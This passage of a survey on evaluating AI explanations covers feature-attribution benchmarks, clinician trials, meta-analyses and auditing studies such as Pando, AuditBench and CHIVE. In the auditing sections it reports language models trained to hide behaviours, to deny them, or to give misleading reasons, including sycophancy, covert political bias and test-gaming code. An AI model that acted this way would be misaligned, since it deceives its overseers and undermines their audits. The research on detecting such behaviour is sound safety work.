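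No method was best overall, and most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and XOR. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) similarly reports that attribution methods often struggled to beat trivial baselines in earlier tests.

The edge filter had an easy task because a smooth background has few sharp edges besides the shape's. Clark and colleagues also warn that the moving shapes were unusually conspicuous, because they had to be strong enough for all the models to learn the task. Still, an engineer looking for the shape would have done better with a filter that uses no information about the network.

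It is harder to tell whether the methods misdescribed the networks, because a network may use background pixels to cancel noise, and a faithful explanation should then include them. A network may also use only part of a shape, so one of the scores measures the share of all attribution that falls anywhere on the shapes. This score doesn't penalize a method for highlighting half a shape, but it does penalize one for correctly highlighting background pixels that cancel noise.

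The type of network also affected the scores. On the moving shapes, explanations of a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, scored much better than explanations of a simpler network, although both networks had solved the task. The simpler one may have used different pixels, or the methods may have described it less well, and an answer key based on the data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

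### Questions about rendered objects

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used questions to control which part of a picture matters. Each of their 10,000 computer-generated images shows 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. A simple question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns exactly one object, so that object's pixels are the correct explanation. A question about another object in the same picture has a different correct explanation, so a method cannot do well by always highlighting the most striking object.

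The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, which involve comparing, counting or locating objects. The researchers trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, then measured how much of each heatmap's total score fell on the right object. These are some of the averages for correctly answered simple questions:

| Method | Share on the right object | Share on any object |
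|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

These figures are inflated, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored best on the same questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when the reference input was a picture in the average colour, but only 0.27 with a black picture, which the method's inventors chose. Gjølbye and colleagues, who tested for suppressor errors on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions, tuned the methods on separate images instead. Arras and colleagues did keep the same settings for the complex questions, and the methods ranked in largely the same order.

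Samek also had a stake in the result. He told BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, that he was "extremely happy" to see LRP do well because it came from a project he had shared with Klaus-Robert Müller. The data and code are public, so others can check the ranking.

The researchers also checked whether the network relies on the object that the question is about. An object's colour is visible only on the object itself, so they repeated the test with colour questions alone. The scores of the three best methods changed by no more than 0.02, which they took as confirmation. But this check uses the heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to judge. A more direct check would be to change the other objects and see whether the network's answer changes. The answer key also leaves out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape.

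### Why the rankings conflict

LRP came first on CLEVR-XAI but was only moderate on the linear data and had no clear lead on XAI-TRIS. Suppressors probably explain much of the difference. The plain grey surface in CLEVR-XAI contains little that a network could use to cancel noise, while the other two tests deliberately include suppressors. A method that reports everything a network uses can therefore do well on CLEVR-XAI but score lower on the other two tests because it correctly reports the suppressors.

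Results on CLEVR-XAI also conflict with those of the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. On CLEVR-XAI, guided backpropagation did fairly well and GradCAM came last, although guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation tests and GradCAM had passed them. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the real prediction. They suspect the same of Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, where Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both did badly.

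Both results for guided backpropagation can be true. In CLEVR-XAI, about four fifths of the attribution it placed on objects fell on the right one, so its heatmaps clearly depended on the question. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's result for pictures with more than one candidate object, whereas Adebayo and colleagues mostly used pictures of a single object.

GradCAM came last partly because of the size of the objects. Its map is coarse, so much of the attribution for a small sphere spills onto the surroundings. Arras and colleagues also took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has and measured what share of them lay on the right object. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels, GradCAM scored 0.55, the same as the gradient. An engineer who only needs to know which region mattered may therefore have less reason to reject GradCAM.

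### Hidden rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow known rules and tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict what the models will do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Each case has 10 named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers.

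The rule behind each model is a decision tree, a series of questions about the fields that ends in yes or no. Each tree uses one to four of the ten fields. For example, a model might report a violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Every model had to give the right answer in more than 95% of test cases. Zhong and colleagues drew the field values at random, so a model could not reach this level by using a field that happened to correlate with the right one, as the network with the savings column could. They do not claim that the models store their rules as trees. They know which fields determine a model's decisions, but not how the model computes those decisions.

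The researchers also controlled what the models say about themselves:

- **Faithful:** the model learned to explain its decisions with the true rule.
- **Absent:** the model learned only to make the decisions.
- **Misleading:** the model learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. The policy model might then blame an unauthorised user and a complex request.

The auditor was an automated pipeline of two OpenAI models. It received 10 random cases with the tested model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the percentage of the tested model's decisions on the new cases that the auditor predicted correctly.

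### Why tools must be compared with questioning

Zhong and colleagues designed the three conditions to address a problem they call the elicitation confounder. If an auditor uses an interpretability tool to discover a model's hidden rule but could have learned the rule by asking the model, the tool deserves little credit. To detect this, an experiment needs a group that only asks questions. The researchers note that AuditBench, a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, does not limit the number of questions, so auditors can often get the hidden information from the model directly.

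They also derive a limit on how much a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision in a new case X, D is the set of example decisions, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. The conditional mutual information I measures how much someone who already has D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If I is zero, the tool adds no information about Y. If I is 0.02 (in units based on the natural logarithm), the tool can raise the accuracy of predicting Y by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

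The limit applies to an ideal auditor who makes the best use of all the information. A real auditor may still benefit from a tool that repeats known facts in a clearer form, so experiments need to measure how well the same auditor does by questioning the model. In Pando, questioning means starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then letting the model continue.

### What the tools added

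The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over all the rules. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for every row.

| What the auditor had besides the 10 examples | Explanations absent | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
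| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a tree-search program as auditor | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with relevance scores that it passes back through the network, much as LRP does. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words the model would predict from them. Circuit tracing follows the chains of internal features that lead to the output.

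In the faithful condition, RelP raised accuracy by 6.4 points over examples alone, but questioning the model raised it by 8.8 points. Without that comparison, RelP would look like a clear success.

When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The margins of error overlap, but the differences are probably more reliable than this overlap implies, because the auditor saw the same models and cases with every tool. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. RelP helped most when there were few examples. With 3 examples instead of 10, it added about 10 points over examples alone in both conditions.

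The tree-search program in the last row of the table did about as well as GPT-5.1 with the gradients, although it used no information from inside the model. It searched for decision trees that fit the 10 examples and took a vote among their predictions. The program had an unfair advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree. Its results still suggest that an auditor could have gotten much of the same improvement without the gradients by reasoning better from the examples.

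Gradients were more useful for finding the relevant fields than for predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in the auditor's inferred rule with those in the true rule, using a score that penalises both missing and wrongly named fields. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised the score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6 points. The auditor often identified the relevant fields but not the exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

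To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores that several tools gave to the five two-valued fields in the car models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The same measure was 19% for the gradient and about 2% or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens's scores mostly depended on which field was being scored, so an auditor using it would have seen that the input mentions a brand whether or not the brand affected the decision.

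The sparse autoencoders may also have lacked features for the rules, because they came from Gemma Scope, a public collection made before the researchers trained the rules into the models. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 versions of the auditor, but raised accuracy on the car models only from 80.7% with RelP to 82.7%.

### From artificial cases to ordinary models

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative because the task is easy. The rules are short, the fields have names and the auditor knows what kind of decision to predict. They reason that a tool that cannot help here is unlikely to solve a harder audit.

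That argument works better for some tools than for others. Pando's rules depend on fields that appear as words in the input, which suits methods that score input words. A real model's hidden goal might depend on something no single word states, such as whether the user seems to be testing it. Gradients over words could be less useful there, while a sparse autoencoder might have a feature for it. Pando gives good reason to doubt that autoencoders can reveal newly trained rules about named fields, but little evidence about this other case. Its models are also small, and its auditor, unlike a real one, could not choose which cases to examine.

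Good results are harder to transfer to other models, because passing a test shows only that a method avoids the faults the designers thought to include. Camburu and colleagues also point out that networks may learn simpler functions on artificial tasks than real tasks require, which makes them easier to explain. *AttributionLab* (2023), which presents a fully synthetic test environment, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive and treats them as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment. A method that fails there has a real fault, and its users should find out whether their own models trigger it.

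Wilming and colleagues recommend simulations with realistic data from the field where the method will be used, because the effect of suppressors may differ greatly between applications. A bank could do this by training copies of its loan model on real application forms, with decisions made by a rule it has chosen, such as one that ignores any income above 50 thousand dollars. It could then check whether the explanations for applicants above that limit correctly show that earning more would not help.

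## Tests of whether explanations help people and AI auditors

The most direct way to test an explanation is to give it to someone and measure what they can do with it. A bank could show one group of loan officers the model's decisions and another group the same decisions with explanations. If the second group is better at predicting the model's next decision, judging applicants or finding a fault in the model, the explanations helped. Pando ran this test with an automated auditor and models with hidden rules. Other researchers have run it with doctors, crowdworkers, and AI agents that investigate larger language models.

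### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict how the model would behave on an altered version of the input. The tester shows a reader an input, the model's output and an explanation, then describes an edit to the input and asks whether the output would change. Afterwards the tester makes the edit and runs the model. The correct answer is therefore a measurement, and nobody needs to know how the model works inside. The result is

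uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the tester asks whether the bank's refused applicant would get the loan with double the income. An officer whose explanation mentions the income ceiling will correctly say no, but one who has read only that a higher income would have helped will say yes, even if that explanation sounds sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would also do badly on this test, because the highlights would not help anyone predict the effect of an edit.

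People can often guess what a model will do, so it is important to subtract their accuracy without the explanation. The test measures the explanation and its reader together, so an uplift of zero could mean that the explanation was wrong, or that it was right and the reader didn't understand it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Most studies with people measure whether explanations improve decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with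 explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

Jabbour and colleagues included an AI prediction with six of the nine cases, and in three of those they had deliberately biased the model. The explanations were heatmaps on the patient's chest X-ray. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, as co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

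The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. An unbiased model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, too little to distinguish from chance.

This result suggests that a faithful explanation may not be enough. The heatmap highlighted the body fat, which showed the model's actual fault, and a clinician who understood this could have ignored the prediction, but few seem to have done so. The written cases simplified hospital work, where a doctor can examine the patient again or order another test. But the researchers had made the bias strong and the highlighted regions irrelevant, so subtler faults would probably be harder to notice.

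Explanations can also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and comparing only the first and last figures would have hidden this.

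Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, report a more favourable result from a much larger experiment. They asked 4,302 people on Amazon's crowdwork site to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no AI help, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved performance. This doesn't contradict the smaller study, because reading a report is a different task from reading a scan, and a layperson has more to learn from an explanation than a neurosurgeon does.

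### How much explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people making decisions that had a right and a wrong answer. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how much performance typically varies between people.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
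|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person given AI predictions and explanations does better than about 70% of people without AI. An effect of 0.09 means the average person given explanations does better than only about 54% of people who saw the prediction alone.

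Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that scored features, those that described a change that would alter the prediction, and those that showed similar examples.

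Haag found only moderate variation between the comparisons, which suggests that the average does not conceal large effects in both directions. Most of the variation came from five unusual comparisons, and removing them left the average at 0.10. A bank that adds explanations to its predictions should therefore expect little improvement in its officers' decisions, unless evidence from its own officers suggests otherwise.

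The average excludes studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so Haag's figures don't measure counterfactual simulatability. It also excludes studies that gave people explanations only after they had finished a task, when they might learn from them. Most experiments give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI told participants whether their decisions had been right. If a clinician never finds out that the patients with highlighted body fat didn't have heart failure, they can't learn what such a heatmap means.

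### More trust is not better judgement

Many studies ask people whether they trust or like an explanation, because this is easier to measure than performance. In the medical-imaging review, trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments. The review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM heatmaps highly for trust and clarity, and an experiment in which explanations based on altered images beat LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The experiment's 118 participants were not medical experts. Only 8 of the studies in the review, about 16%, had a low risk of bias.

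More trust improves decisions only when the model is right and the user is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with 224 dermatologists, found that those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept advice that corrected their own mistake, but less likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Trust explained between a fifth and a quarter of the variation between dermatologists on each measure. An explanation that raises trust in every prediction will therefore help users when the model is accurate and harm their decisions when it is biased.

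Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people accepted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation. Other studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 papers on explainability. Several found more trust and reliance, especially with heatmaps in complex visual tasks, while others found that trust didn't rise, that work slowed or that mental effort increased. A bank would learn very little about whether to use explanations by asking its officers how much they liked them.

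### AI agents as auditors

Experiments with people are slow, and someone who has found out what is wrong with a model can't audit it again without already knowing the answer. This is a particular problem for auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a language model and challenge a team to find it. Teams of people have played a few such games, and in one from 2025, three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scored its answers. Researchers can start an AI agent afresh as often as they like, so they can compare many tools on many models.

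For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

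The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
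|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. Sampling the user's turn makes the model write what the user might say next, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with certain words. A second language model helped by writing many varied prompts for these techniques and returning all the results.

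Sampling the user's turn worked particularly well on the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find it.

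White-box tools, which use a model's internals, did help on some models. On one version of the model that was sceptical of laws on AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper. Averaged over all the behaviours, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Honesty steering, which changes the activations to make the model more honest, made results worse because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have.

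### Good tools that did not help

AuditBench also offers a rare comparison between a tool's score on its own and its usefulness to an auditor. While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quick test of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on that test but did not help the auditing agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

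They found three reasons for it. First, the agent often failed to use a tool, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Second, noisy output misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and many of them were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Third, even good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

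Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better on all three counts. The gap is still a problem for the computed scores that researchers use to compare explanation methods, because a method can produce relevant information that its users fail to turn into an answer. Similarly, the clinicians who accepted the diagnosis of heart failure had seen the highlighted body fat but did not use it to question the diagnosis.

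### Behaviours that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by a short burst of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It runs a language model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
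2. Another language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways, reruns the model and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the arithmetic, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 runs. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of doing the calculation.

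Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test of counterfactual simulatability. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The edits with little or no effect were not obviously irrelevant, because the investigating agent had selected each one as promising enough to try.

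The predictor either had only the conversation or could also use one of three tools that read activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The third is a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table shows the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

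| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Making more tool calls made no improvement, and neither did having another AI model search overnight for better prompts and settings. Members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools, so the result went against their interests.

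### Why the tools failed here

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Claude changed its yes-or-no answer on roughly a tenth of the claims, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations showed no sign that it distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the reminder would have no effect.

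In another case, a user asked about the goals that video streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. Before using the tool, it had favored the right answer.

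Both cases depend on what causes a behaviour, and the tools almost never reported causes. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly connected the edited feature with the behaviour in only three. It gave weaker hints more often, but the predictor could usually find the same information in the conversation.

This explains much of the conflict with earlier auditing games, in which the same kinds of tools had helped. In one game, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. The word did not appear in the prompt but was active inside the model, so an auditor could find it by looking for active concepts that the prompt did not explain. The parameter names that misled Gemma, however, were in the prompt. An auditor had to work out that they, and not something else in a 50-line program, had caused the mistake, and a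 list of active concepts does not show which part of the program was responsible.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Changing the activations would come close to doing the same. This rule excludes steering and other interventions, including the swaps used to test circuits in the MIB benchmark. It also leaves the best possible score unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

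Anyone with access to the model could also answer these questions by running the edit, so nobody needs a tool for them. Developers mostly want such tools for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the others. This is reasonable for tools meant to explain why a model did something. Failure on these questions is weaker evidence about tools that only need to detect a concept, which is the approach that worked for the secret word.

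Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test with other experiments. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older language models without revealing the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the descriptions may have hinted at the cause because their writers already knew it. Still, a tool that suggests hypotheses should have to outperform a language model that guesses from a description of the behaviour.

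The researchers also trained models to explain themselves. After training on CHIVE's experiments, Qwen3-8B became much better at predicting how edits would affect its own answers. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted those effects equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen was using private knowledge of its own workings. When the researchers trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often false.

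### How training changes the result

Planted behaviours remain useful because researchers know what they planted, but the planting method can affect which tools succeed. In AuditBench, some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Some were trained not to confess by imitating good denials, and others were also penalised for confessing. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the models trained with documents and imitation, but in only 22% on those trained with conversations and penalties. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easier group from 40% to 47% on average, but lowered it on the harder group by about four points.

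Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suspected that such training also damages the models in ways that affect the tools. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, named by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. The researchers took 80 of Pando's models, which had learned by imitating correct answers, and trained new versions with the same rules using direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

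Pando's models had kept about 86% of the original model's score for general conversation but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining improved both scores. It also changed the comparison with questioning the model, which Pando's designers had considered essential. Before retraining, some of Pando's models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the retrained model gives a reason and the auditor does better. Some of Pando's models may therefore have failed to give reasons because the training had damaged their ability to converse, which an auditor would not expect of a model in ordinary use.

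The logit lens, which had not helped in Pando, improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection. The closer a model's general knowledge was to the original model's, the more the logit lens revealed about its planted behaviour (correlation 0.76).

The researchers also trained models with three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then examined 163 of these models, and the results varied by bias. A tool that translates activations into words revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. All three white-box tools helped the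 auditor find the racial bias, while honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

These are correlations, and retraining changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues do not claim that restoring a model's general abilities makes a tool work better. Their results show that a ranking of tools on one set of planted behaviours may not hold for another set, even if the models behave in the same way. They recommend preference training, then averaging the trained weights with the original ones. In one of their medical models, a mixture of 80% trained and 20% original weights kept the bias at full strength and recovered much of the lost ability.

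### Finding flaws through queries alone

An auditor may not need access to a model's internal parts. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much a strong language model could discover by querying a prediction model, an approach similar to the one Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They trained eight models, including neural networks, decision trees and simpler formulas, on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model predicts death or disability from 25 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure.

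The researchers then made three faulty copies of each model, with one flaw per copy. One kind of flaw understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, for example by predicting 27% instead of 50%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that a dangerous symptom lowered the predicted risk. The third added a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to test a model on invented patients, but it saw only the predictions. Nobody told it that some models contained planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before the test began.

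GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of faulty copies, or 96%. It also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On patients not used to write the formulas, they reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, measured on a logarithmic scale of risk, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula fitted by an analyst. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's, so a doctor would struggle to read them. For two neural networks, the researchers also let the auditor see the weights, which raised the accuracy of its formulas only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.1%.

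Liu and Yang wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, while GPT-6 Astra had to determine what counted as a problem. A hospital could use such a program to check for specific faults it is worried about, but a language model is more useful when the hospital doesn't know which faults to look for.

Of the language model's 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the audited model but too small to count, usually a minor step in a model built from decision trees. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the audited model at all. Someone would therefore have to test each report on the audited model before acting on it, which is easy when that model answers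 queries.

Liu and Yang also tested whether the auditor could discover anything new about stroke. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws, and 11% of them held up in patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A conventional statistical search produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. When the researchers first discarded relationships that failed a check on the original patients, the two approaches were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. GPT-6 Astra could accurately describe what a model had learned, but much of this was noise.

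## Toolkits, disagreeing metrics and official standards

Researchers who invent an explanation method do not have to run any particular test before publishing. Some have run trials with doctors, while others have shown a few heatmaps that looked sensible. Free software makes many of the tests easy to run, and several official bodies have published documents on explainable AI. Researchers still disagree about which results show that an explanation is good and whether one standard could suit every use.

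### What published papers tested

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. In 33% of these, the only evidence was a handful of examples that looked convincing. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the method's intended field of use, or about 5% of all the papers.

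The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, but the share with a user study stayed around 20%. Nauta and colleagues read only the main text of each paper, so they may have missed tests in appendices.

A later count looks much worse. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a study with people in only 128 (0.7%). However, they checked by hand only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Their list left out the very common term "user study", so the search could miss papers that used only that term.

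The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.7%. The 22% from the earlier review may be too high for the whole field, because that review covered only papers from selective conferences that introduced a new method. Of the 128 confirmed studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and Suh and colleagues found that many simply asked participants whether they thought the result was explainable.

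### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues also sorted the qualities that researchers want from an explanation into twelve properties, which they call Co-12 because every name begins with "Co":

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithfully the explanation describes the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
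| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | How well it shows why this outcome occurred and not another |
| Covariate complexity | How understandable its features and their interactions are |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How well its format and organisation work |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
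| Coherence | How well it fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

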